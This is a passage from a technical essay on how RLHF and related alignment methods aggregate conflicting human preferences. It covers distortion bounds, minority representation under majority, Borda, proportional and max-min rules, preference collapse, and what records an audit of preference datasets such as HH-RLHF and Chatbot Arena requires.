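Nash learning avoids the error because it compares each policy with others that are also near the reference policy. Those policies mostly produce R and S, and R beats S 73% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the guarantee of D relative to the best policy within the same distance of the reference policy. This holds for any reference policy, any distance limit, and any comparison pool that contains every response. The argument is the same as for the lottery, except that the opponents must be within the distance limit. It also covers the usual penalty on distance, where the benchmark is the best policy no further from the reference policy than the trained one.

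The example needs a severe mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference policy. With R and S equally common, T must make up more than about 99.94% of the pool, even though the reference policy almost never produces it. Such a mismatch is more plausible when a developer reuses comparisons of text from a different model. A developer who samples the pool from the reference policy would avoid it, but Gölz and colleagues do not settle how high the distortion of reward-based training can go in that case. They know only that it can still reach about β.

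Halpern and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Kazusato Oko and co-authors with a title more favourable to RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

The results so far assume that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some responses tend to appear together, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit at any β, however small. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' comparisons of language models. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent.

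### What a worst-case bound leaves out

A bound of this kind describes the worst-case population that the assumptions allow. In the main example with a β of 20, the bounds on the ratio are about 10 for the maximal lottery and 20 for Borda. Both rules choose B, so the actual ratio for each is 0.5625/0.4225, or 1.33.

The order of the bounds doesn't determine which rule is better for a particular population either. Borda chooses B whether β is 10 or 50. The lottery chooses C at 10, which is better than B, and A at 50, which is worse. A developer would need to know something about how utilities vary among real users to say which case is more typical.

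Alipour and Goyal point out a more basic weakness, which is that people in the model choose according to the difference between utilities, while distortion measures their ratio. Suppose everyone values one response at 0.02 and another at 0.01. At a β of 5, about 51% of comparisons favour the better response, and choosing the worse one loses half the available utility. If the utilities are 0.92 and 0.91, the comparisons split the same way, but choosing the worse response loses about 1%. The worst cases for distortion often involve responses that are nearly worthless to most people, where a small absolute loss produces a large ratio.

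For these reasons, the bounds seem more useful for identifying dangerous designs than for ranking good ones. The difference between a bound of 2.5 and a bound of 5 may never matter in practice. An exponential or unlimited loss caused by the choice of pairs is a better reason to check how they were chosen.

### Two comparisons from the same person

The impossibility result applies to anonymous comparisons, so one remedy is to record which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe two 2026 papers that take this approach, one by Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors and one by Luise Ge and co-authors. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Even under this assumption, a developer with only one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons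 per person, and under some further conditions, the developer can recover how preferences are distributed in the population and then maximise the average or any other summary of people's utilities.

Repeating the same question can reveal firm preferences, as described earlier, but it doesn't always show which side cares more. In the population where 19.9% care strongly about A and the rest care slightly about B, suppose each person compares the two responses twice and makes mistakes independently. Then 31% would choose A both times and 31% would choose B both times, and the figures would be the same if the strong minority favoured B. A third comparison breaks the tie, with 23.8% choosing A every time and 19.3% choosing B every time.

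Even this works only if people answer afresh each time, because someone who repeats a remembered answer provides no new information. Comparisons of different pairs avoid that problem, and the two papers use the features to connect one pair with another. But if people never make mistakes, doubling all of a person's weights leaves their answers unchanged, so a common unit still requires an assumption.

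### Choosing the best of three

A single choice among three responses can distinguish this population from an indifferent one, which pairwise comparisons can't do. If we add a second response that everyone values exactly as they value B, every pair still splits 50–50. Suppose each person then picks the best of the three with probabilities proportional to exp(β · utility), the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The minority picks A 98.7% of the time and the majority picks it 23.3% of the time, so A gets 38.3% of all choices, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent.

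The extra response helps because it splits the majority's votes but barely affects the minority's. Halpern and colleagues report that Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors (2026) prove a general result of this type. In their model of hidden utilities, best-of-three choices identify nearly everything about the population's preferences if certain structural conditions hold.

The support for both approaches comes from theorems that assume a particular model of choice. The theorems show that the information exists in principle, but not how many annotators a developer would need or how well the methods would work if people chose in some other way. The signal can also be weak. In this example, it is a difference of five percentage points, even though the population was constructed to make it easy to see.

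### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better, so the time an annotator takes may indicate how strong their preference is. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Federico Echenique and co-authors that uses response times to estimate preferences, including in populations whose members disagree. Developers can record these times without asking extra questions.

A standard model of decisions in psychology shows why this could help. A person accumulates noisy evidence at a rate proportional to the utility gap and decides when the evidence reaches a threshold for one response or the other. The resulting choices follow the same logistic curve. In this model, one person's utility gap is proportional to

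(chance of choosing A − chance of choosing B) / average decision time

At a β of 5, doubling the gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of choosing the better response only from 92% to 99%, but it cuts the average decision time by about 42%. Decision times therefore still help estimate the size of the gap in the flat part of the curve, where choice probabilities barely change.

This is harder to apply to long responses. Most of the recorded time may go on reading, and a quick answer may come from someone who read neither response. Cautious people also need more evidence before they choose, so they take longer however strongly they prefer one response. A developer who compares times between people without correcting for this would mistake their caution for indifference.

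### Grades and ratings

A more direct approach is to ask annotators whether a response is slightly better or much better. Suppose "much better" means a gap of more than 0.5, and everyone applies this definition correctly. In the first population, 60% say that A is slightly better and 40% say that B is much better. In the second, 60% say that A is much better and 40% say that B is slightly better. Both populations favour A by 60% to 40%, so we need the grades to tell them apart.

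Grades show that intensities differ, but the developer still has to decide how much each grade counts. In the first population, B wins only if "much better" counts more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better". In the main example, 80% of people say that B is slightly better and 20% say that C is much better, so C beats B only if "much better" counts more than four times as much. The true ratio of the gaps is 18 to 1, but no annotator reports it. Annotators may also disagree about what "much better" means.

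With ratings, people give the numbers directly, so weights are unnecessary. Rating is the only one of these methods that produces an average without a model of how people make mistakes, but it has the scale problems described earlier.

### The incentive to exaggerate

In a simple majority vote between two responses, nobody gains by lying, because a false answer can only help the response they like less. When strength of preference affects the result, people can gain by overstating it, as in the earlier example of range voting.

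If both sides exaggerate, the ratings lose the information about intensity. Suppose everyone in the first population rates their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. A then leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, although honest ratings would put B ahead by 0.30. If everyone in the second population does the same, A also leads by 0.20 there. The two populations are again indistinguishable, and averaging the ratings is now equivalent to taking a majority vote.

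Pairwise comparisons with noisy answers offer a similar opportunity. At a β of 5, A wins 38% of the comparisons in the first population, because its supporters often choose B by mistake. If they took enough care to choose A every time, they would raise its share to 60% without lying.

A developer can limit exaggeration by restricting how many comparisons each annotator can mark as important, for example to ten out of a hundred. Someone who uses a mark on a trivial preference then has one fewer for a preference that matters to them. The marks therefore give better evidence of which comparisons matter most to each person. However, the limit gives everyone the same total influence, so the developer can't tell from the marks whether one person cares more than another overall.

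How much people would exaggerate probably depends on their stake in the result. Paid annotators who will never use the model have little reason to exaggerate, but also little reason to think hard about how much they care. The problem is more serious when a developer invites users or interest groups to shape the model's behaviour, because they have strong preferences and a reason to overstate them.

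## What minority views receive

Counting strength of preference gives people a reason to exaggerate, but ignoring it mainly hurts minorities. A group that loses most votes can ask that its strong interests count for more than other people's weak ones, that it get a share of outcomes proportional to its size, or that a floor limit how badly it does.

In the main example, group 3 makes up 20% of the population. The table shows what the group gets if everyone answers truthfully and without mistakes.

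| Rule | Answers given | Average utility for group 3 | Lowest average utility of any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | C | 1.00 | 0.35 (group 2) |
| Borda, and so the Bradley–Terry fit | B | 0.10 | 0.10 (group 3) |
| Majority rule and the maximal lottery | A | 0 | 0 (group 3) |
| A random person's favourite | A 55%, B 25%, C 20% | 0.225 | 0.225 (group 3) |

Only average utility depends on how much group 3 cares, but it does not guarantee that every group will win on some prompts. A group that cares slightly less than everyone else about every prompt could lose on all of them.

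Economists call choosing a randomly drawn person's favourite response random dictatorship. Under this rule, group 3 gets its favourite, C, one time in five, in proportion to its size. The other four times, its members get a response they value at 0.10 or 0.

None of these rules guarantees each group a minimum utility. Average utility happens to give every group at least 0.35, but it would still select C if C were worth nothing to group 2.

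### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most users, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

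Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and value an answer that omits the grant 0.02 more than one that mentions it, while the other 20% value the answer that mentions it 0.60 more. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.104, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, the ideal trained policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

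Income affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, so more comparisons from the same customers would not help. A representative sample would help only if most students had low incomes. If the conversation revealed a student's income, the reward model could learn to score the grant highly for students who need it.

The example makes a strong case for counting intensity because the minority's need is plainly real. But an average counts a reported utility gap the same way whatever the reason for it. In the main example, C would still have the highest average utility if group 3 shrank to 6% of the population and the other groups kept their relative sizes. C would also win if those 6% wanted it because it insulted somebody, or if they had exaggerated how much they cared.

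A proportional rule limits that danger, since a group of 6% gets about 6% of the answers however strong it claims its preferences are. The rule would also give people who want abusive answers a proportional share, so a developer would probably exclude some responses before applying it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that researchers report what they exclude, who decides what is excluded, and whether the exclusions suppress some populations more than others.

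### Averaged models of moral choice

Minorities can also get less than a proportional share when a developer averages people's preferences. In 2018, Noothigattu and co-authors proposed a way to turn the Moral Machine answers into a decision rule for self-driving cars. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of an outcome, then averaged the weights across people. The car would choose the outcome that scored higher under the average weights.

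Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this method for a population with two groups, whose members all agree within each group. They treat each list of weights as a vector of length 1 and assume that the differences between outcomes point equally often in every direction. Two vectors that are φ degrees apart then disagree on φ/180 of all pairs. If the average vector lies ψ degrees from the majority's, the minority wins ψ/φ of the disputes. For a minority with share s of the population,

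tan ψ = s · sin φ / (1 − s + s · cos φ)

The table applies this formula to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority's share is always below 30%, and it falls as the groups disagree more. When the groups are directly opposed, the minority's vector makes the average shorter but doesn't change its direction, and only the direction affects the car's decisions.

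This is less unfair than it looks if the strength of preferences should count. The average vector sides with the minority whenever the minority's utility gap, multiplied by 30%, exceeds the majority's gap multiplied by 70%. The minority therefore wins the disputes that matter much more to it than to the majority. When the groups are directly opposed, both care equally about every dispute, so the larger group always wins. Averaging therefore takes strong interests into account but does not deliver proportional shares.

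Strategic answers make the minority's position worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's true direction. Suppose the groups are 90° apart and the minority makes up 30%. If the majority tilts its reported vector about 25° away from the minority's, the tilt cancels the minority's effect on the direction of the average. The minority then wins no disputes, compared with 25.8% when everyone is honest. It can't do better by changing its own report, so this is an equilibrium.

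Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group randomises its report. For a minority of 30%, such an equilibrium exists only if the two groups' preferences are less than about 155° apart. At larger angles, whatever the groups report, one of them can gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues treat each group as a single player in these results, but they also sketch an argument that members don't need to coordinate.

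One alternative is to take the median of each weight separately. This removes the incentive to lie in the two-group case, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship also removes this incentive and gives the minority exactly its share. Economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance and is poorly suited to momentous decisions. Feffer (2023) adds in a summary that people may not want to be subject to a stranger's preferences.

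*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a proportional rule, the angular mean, that still produces a single set of weights. With two groups, it gives each at least its proportional share of disputes, whatever the angle between their weight vectors. Under the ordinary average and Borda's rule, the minority's share falls towards zero as the groups approach direct opposition. But a proportional share may be worth little to the minority. If the groups are directly opposed, a vector that lets a 30% minority win 30% of disputes must point 54° away from the majority's, and so puts weight on features that neither group cares about. The minority then wins mostly when the outcomes differ little on the features the groups do care about.

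Another approach is to share out wins over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data to compare five of these proportional rules with two other rules. One chooses the option with the most supporters, and the other follows a single model trained on everyone's answers. These two made the same choice in 84% of rounds, which suggests the single model mostly followed majority or plurality opinion. The five proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally and left people at the 25th percentile better off.

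### How a 60 to 40 split becomes one answer

A minority can lose what influence it has when the developer trains the policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer response x to response y, and a reward model captures this perfectly. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy, the odds of giving x instead of y are

(π₀(x) / π₀(y)) · (60/40)^(1/λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Share of x if the reference policy splits evenly | Share of x if the reference policy gives y 90% of the time |
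|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A weak penalty magnifies the majority's lead, as in the earlier example of a 55 to 45 split. The last column shows that a strong penalty can instead preserve a bias the reference policy had before anyone gave feedback. With no penalty, the trained policy produces x every time, even when the split is only 51 to 49.

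Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They stress the role of the reference policy. If the reference policy almost never produces one of two responses, the trained policy may almost never produce that response either, however many people prefer it.

An experiment tested for this using pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policies usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer text is less likely to appear word for word. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about opinions than about wording, because a view can be expressed in many different texts and may be common even if each of those texts is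 rare.

Xiao and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Santurkar and co-authors, who found in 2023 that language models often gave over 99% probability to the dominant answer on questions of opinion. More recent results are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier findings that preference training reduces the variety of a model's output, but in its own experiments with supervised fine-tuning, some models were more varied than the human texts they should match. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which preference-trained models kept more variety among their high-quality answers. The training objective therefore risks collapse but does not make it inevitable, and a drop in variety does not by itself show that minority opinions have disappeared.

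The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied output. The policy maximises

average of r(y) − log π(y)

and the solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so a 60 to 40 preference produces a 60 to 40 split. The difficulty is that most possible strings are nonsense, and there are so many of them that together they receive a large share of the probability. OPT-1.3B's text became unreadable under this objective. The usable version applies the new term only to responses that the reference policy gives at least some minimum probability.

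This version reduced the mismatch between the trained policy and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, a policy that closely matches the reward model may still not match the population. With the scores fitted to the main example, a perfectly matched policy would give A 36% of the time, B 45% and C 19%, although 55% of people like A best.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

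To provide a floor, a developer can train for whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits a separate reward model r_g for each group g and chooses the policy that maximises

min over groups of (average of r_g(y)) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the main example, without the penalty, the best policy gives B 68% of the time and C 32%, and never gives A, the favourite of 55% of people. Groups 2 and 3 then both have an average utility of 0.384, and no other mixture gives the worst-off group more.

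Group size makes no difference to this calculation. If group 3 were 1% of the population, the answers would be the same. Majorities therefore lose much of their control, and the developer's choice of which groups to recognise has a large effect, because an unrecognised group gets no protection.

A rule that favours the worst-off group also depends on the zero points of people's utilities, which comparisons between responses don't determine. Groups can therefore gain by claiming to be worse off. If group 3 reported utilities 0.20 lower for every response, C's share would rise from 32% to 53%.

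A further problem is that small groups' reward models are trained on little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the max-min method served a minority worse as its share of the data shrank. It proposes using everyone's comparisons to learn the features that groups share, so that a small group's data are needed only to learn how that group differs.

A developer could also collect more feedback from people whose preferences the data represent poorly. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a system in which a language model predicts most people's choices and a limited number of human labels replace some of the predictions. They prove that allocating those labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group with very inaccurate data, even when there are enough labels to meet every group's minimum. Their method gives extra weight to people whose predicted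 choices are least accurate, and to any group that the developer designates. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75–86% of the average performance gap between training only on predicted labels and training only on true ones. The people in this experiment were role-played personas with synthetic preferences, so it doesn't show how well the method works with real annotators.

### Giving answers in proportion to support

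Random dictatorship depends on people's favourites, which pairwise comparisons may not reveal. Suppose 35% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 20% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The majority margins are the same as in the main example, but C is now nobody's favourite. A method that uses only the pooled comparisons can't determine whether C should get 20% of the answers or none.

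Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pairwise comparisons to set an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so that share can't be higher than the response's lowest win rate. Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit.

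| Response | Lowest win rate | Probability | Actual share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 45.8% | 55% |
| B | 0.45 | 37.5% | 25% |
| C | 0.20 | 16.7% | 20% |

The limits add up to 1.20, so every response is guaranteed at least 1/1.20, or 83%, of its share of first choices. The developer can calculate this minimum without knowing who belongs to which group. With only two responses, the limits equal the vote shares, and a 60 to 40 split produces answers in exactly that proportion.

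The guarantee can be much weaker when there are many responses. Suppose there are m responses and the population splits 50–50 on every pair. The population could then consist of two equal groups, with any two of the responses as their favourites. Some response must get a probability of 1/m or less, so a group making up 50% of the population might get only 2/m of its proportional share, which is 2% of that share when there are 100 responses. Adding paraphrases of one response can also reduce the probability of the others. If the developer adds four paraphrases of B to the main example, each version of B has a lowest win rate of 0.45, so together they take 75% of the probability and C's share falls to under 7%.

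A proportional rule can't always give a Condorcet winner all the answers. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each limit u by exp(κ · u) before converting the limits to probabilities. Setting κ to 0 gives the proportional version. As κ becomes very large, the rule selects the minimax winner, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the main example, a κ of 10 gives A 76%, B 23% and C under 1%.

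A group can still gain by lying, but the gain is limited. If group 3 falsely ranked A above B, B's limit would fall from 0.45 to 0.25, and C's probability would rise from 16.7% to 20%, the most the group could achieve here. In general, no group can raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between its population share and 100%.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF and Nash learning won about 78% and 77% of comparisons against a random recommendation, but gave at least one group's favourite no probability. The proportional version won 60%, and gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, on average over the trials. They also fine-tuned a small language model on questions about favourite colours. Direct preference optimisation won 86% of comparisons against the original model but gave at least one colour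 no probability. With the proportional version, the win rate fell to 62%, but every colour's probability was at least 9% of its share of first choices. The differences were smaller on more ordinary prompts, partly because another language model had to judge which group each answer suited.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can preserve disagreement for longer by fitting several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a weighted ensemble in which the total weight of the reward models that score x above y matches the share of people who prefer x to y. If 60% of people prefer x, those models should carry 60% of the weight. The method doesn't need group labels.

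Such an ensemble can be small. Suppose a developer could use the true reward functions of k randomly chosen people. For any pair of options, the share that prefers the first would differ between the ensemble and the population by an average squared difference of at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward functions, the typical difference is 10 percentage points or less. In practice, the developer can't see these reward functions and must infer an ensemble from comparisons. The paper proves that small, approximately calibrated ensembles always exist, but that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally hard.

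A calibrated ensemble can still leave out the real minority. Reward models with the rankings and weights of the alternative population above (35%, 20% and 45%) would be perfectly calibrated for the main example, but none of them would put C first. Small groups can also be missed by chance. A random sample of 25 people has a 78% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

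*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies the related problem of representing many people's rankings with a few. It gives a negative result for proportional representation in general, but shows that proportionality on pairs is possible in two special cases. In one, the responses lie along a line, as in Duncan Black's condition. In the other, the people can be lined up so that the preference between any two responses switches at most once along the line.

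To answer a prompt, a developer with an ensemble of reward models still has to average them, draw one at random or let the user choose. Averaging could remove the disagreement that the ensemble was meant to preserve.

### Different policies for different groups

The last remedy is to drop the single target and give each group its favourite response. In the main example, this produces an average utility of 0.63, compared with 0.5625 when everyone gets C.

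When groups don't overlap, the developer can simply train a policy for each one. But a user may be over 60, a parent and a beginner, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids training a policy for each combination by keeping one lottery over responses for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. After each training comparison, the algorithm shifts the lotteries of the annotator's groups towards the winner and away from the loser, and gives more weight to those that did better than the mixture.

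There is a proof that, with enough data, no single lottery close enough to the reference policy can beat the learned policy by a noticeable margin within any named group. The distortion bound D that Nash learning achieves for the whole population then holds for each group separately. A group's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons from its members, so small groups again need a large total sample.

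Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person in the training data, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well it served each group. A group's distortion here is the average utility of the best fixed lottery for that group divided by the average utility the group got.

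| Method | Mean distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

At a distortion of 1.28, the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility that its best fixed lottery would have given it, compared with about 93% at 1.08. Both methods that trained one policy for everyone did worse on this measure than serving the coffees at random. They raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups.

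The simulated people made no mistakes in this test, so the theoretical bound did not apply. The advantage remained when the researchers added mistakes, with distortions of 1.09 and 1.27 at a β of 4. In a second test, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The group-conditioned policy scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36. Both tests are exploratory. The researchers had seen the coffee data before they chose the groups, and choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing text. The results show that useful group labels can help, but not that a developer would know which labels to use for a general chatbot.

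The developer must name the groups before training and know which group each user belongs to afterwards. In the college-aid example, the chatbot would need some indication of a student's income, which students may not want to share. A group label is also a poor guide to the views of people who differ from the rest of their group, so a minority within the group can face the same problem.

Fully personal models avoid group labels. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports them by arguing that disadvantages add up. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more common option on each of formality, detail and style, and the three preferences are independent. A model that follows the majority suits only 34% of people in all three respects, and about 3% get the opposite of what they want on all three.

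Personal models can't settle conflicts between the "nosy" preferences described earlier, and they may also be easier to manipulate. When a policy for a small group depends on a few hundred annotators, it takes far fewer false answers to change it than to change a policy trained on everyone. One open problem An and Du list is how to protect minority values without unstable over-personalisation or targeted manipulation of the models that serve particular subgroups.

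## What can be audited

If annotators lie, or a developer discards a minority's answers, an outsider may want to check whether this changed the result. How far they can do so depends on the aggregation method and the records the developer keeps. A method is auditable to the extent that an outsider can recompute the outcome from stored data, trace whose judgements it is based on, and tell how small a change would reverse it.

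### Reversal thresholds in the example

In the main example, with truthful answers and no mistakes, the three rules with different winners also have different weak points.

| Rule | Winner | Data needed to recompute it | Change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | votes on each pair | more than 5 points of the population switch from A to B |
| Borda | B | votes on each pair, and the mix of the comparison pool | C falls below one sixth of the pool |
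| Average utility | C | everyone's ratings, on a common scale | group 3's rating of C falls below 0.30 |

The majority's choice of A is the easiest to check. It depends only on group 1, because nobody else prefers A to either alternative, and the count of 55 to 45 shows how many people would have to change sides to reverse it.

An auditor could verify every vote share and still not know whether B should win under Borda's rule, because B outranks A only if C makes up more than one sixth of the pool. In an evenly mixed pool, A would draw level with B if 7.5% of the population, all from group 3, moved A above B and changed nothing else. The Borda result therefore survives slightly more switching between A and B than the majority result does, but it also depends on the makeup of the pool, which the vote shares don't show.

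Under average utility, C's average is 0.3625 plus a fifth of group 3's rating of C, and B's average is 0.4225, so B overtakes C when that rating falls below 0.30. Group 3's rating is 1.00, so its members would have to be overstating C's value more than threefold for the choice of C to be wrong. An auditor can add up the ratings in seconds but can't rule this out, because the ratings don't show whether 1.00 means the same to group 3 as it would to group 1. Normalising everyone's ratings gives a different winner.

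Lotteries are also hard to audit, because one answer provides almost no information about the probabilities used to choose it. In the cycle example, the maximal lottery gives B 20% of the time. An auditor would need about 1,500 answers to estimate that figure to within two percentage points.

### Scores and tallies

When each response has a single score, an auditor can see which response training will favour and by how much, which is harder to see in a table of votes. A pairwise tally is easier to recount because each figure is a number of votes, and an auditor can settle a dispute about responses A and B without looking at any other pair. With fitted scores, one wrong figure in the data can shift every score.

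An auditor with the vote shares and the pool can check a set of Bradley–Terry scores without repeating the fit, so the difference in recounting is smaller than it seems. The scores are right if each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones, as B's did earlier at 1.25. A maximal lottery can be checked similarly, by computing its expected margin against each response.

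Inspecting scores reveals less than inspecting the vote tally, because scores can hide a majority cycle or a reversed majority. A developer who can publish only one of the two should publish the tally, with the number of comparisons for each pair, because readers can compute the scores from it but can't recover the votes from the scores.

Both forms are much less transparent when a neural network generalises from the labels. A reward model scores responses that no annotator has seen, and a pairwise preference model predicts votes that nobody cast, so an auditor has no existing labels to recount and can only test the predictions against new ones. If the model predicts that 70% of people prefer one response to another, 400 new labels for that pair would check the prediction to within about 4.5 percentage points, but they would not check its predictions for other pairs.

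A network can also pass such tests without following the intended rule. An and Du describe work by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which neural networks trained to imitate voting rules predicted the winners accurately but often violated the axioms that define those rules, particularly on preferences unlike the training data. One likely reason is that many axioms matter only in unusual sets of preferences, which a sample of ordinary elections rarely contains. An and Du list two related open problems: proving after training that a network satisfies an axiom such as monotonicity, and extracting a readable description of the rule it has learned.

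### The records an audit needs

A released file of winning and losing responses is not enough for an audit. The developer also needs to keep:

- Annotator identifiers. Without them, 55 votes for A could come from 55 people or from one person who answered 55 times. Coded identifiers are enough for most checks, so the developer doesn't have to publish names.
- Every label collected before majority voting. The majority label alone doesn't show whether one changed vote would reverse it, as after a 3–2 vote, or three, as after a 5–0 vote.
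- How the developer sampled the pairs, including which models wrote the responses and which responses the developer filtered out.
- The rule for ties.
- The instructions and criteria that annotators received.

The rule for counting ties can change which response wins. Suppose people split evenly between x and y. Against a third response z, 30% prefer x, 10% prefer z and 60% call it a tie, while y beats z by 65% to 35% with no ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, x scores 60% against z, and y comes first overall. If the developer drops ties, x scores 75% and comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena counts a win as two matches won and a tie as one win and one loss, which is the half-and-half rule, and that the platform has also suggested dropping ties. Because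 the platform has released sets of past votes and its method of calculation, outsiders can recompute its rankings from those votes under either rule.

Public preference datasets for training usually contain less. Each entry in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset consists of a conversation, two possible final replies and a label for the preferred one. Its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are in separate subsets, so an auditor can at least tell which criterion applied. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for the more helpful and the safer response. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that neither dataset has a complete list of the principles that guided its creation, although PKU-SafeRLHF names specific categories of harm.

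Developers have disclosed some information about how they instruct and choose annotators. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They also note that OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labellers. An audit of OpenAI's labels alone would not reveal the effect of that criterion, because people who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to become labellers.

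### Annotators' discretion

Buyl and colleagues use the term alignment discretion for the freedom annotators have to decide which response is better. They measured it on both datasets with 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public for chatbot rules. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one followed each principle better, or whether the principle favoured neither. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

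When the principles agreed with each other, the human label still contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that it is better described as misreading or ignoring the principles' text.

Neither description seems quite fair to the annotators, because they weren't working from these principles. A label that contradicts all 21 principles might follow a reasonable one that isn't on the list, or it might be a slip by the annotator or an error by GPT-4o. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF went against the agreed principles less often than the human labels did, in 21–23% of cases, which suggests that some of the human figure is noise that training smoothed out. GPT-4o's own rate was only 0.65%, but that mostly shows that it agreed with its own judgements of the principles.

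The method is more useful where principles conflict. For any two principles, an auditor can count how often annotators sided with each, and fit a priority score to every principle as the Bradley–Terry model does for responses. The scores show, for example, whether annotators tend to put avoiding harm above being helpful. Comparing the scores for people with those for a reward model shows where training has changed the order. An outsider can then get some idea of what the labels reward, even if the developer never wrote it down.

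### A test for hidden disagreement

Without annotator identifiers, an auditor can still look for signs that the labels mix different preferences. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this purpose. Instead of one score, each response gets a range of possible values, described by a mean m and a standard deviation s. For a comparison in which response a beat response b, the loss is

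−log Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that a wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the prediction falls to 59%.

The extra number helps with responses that divide people. A response that half the population loves and half hates will win about half its comparisons, whether its opponents are good or bad. A wide distribution fits this pattern well, but a single score can't, because a score that ties with good opponents should beat bad ones. A second version of the method gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. The loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that a value drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b, with ties counted as half.

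The test statistic is the explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

It lies between 0 and 1. A low value means that much of the variation in value comes from something missing from the data, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. This could be the annotator's identity, the criterion they used or a passing mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted both versions to HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is known from the two subsets.

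| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
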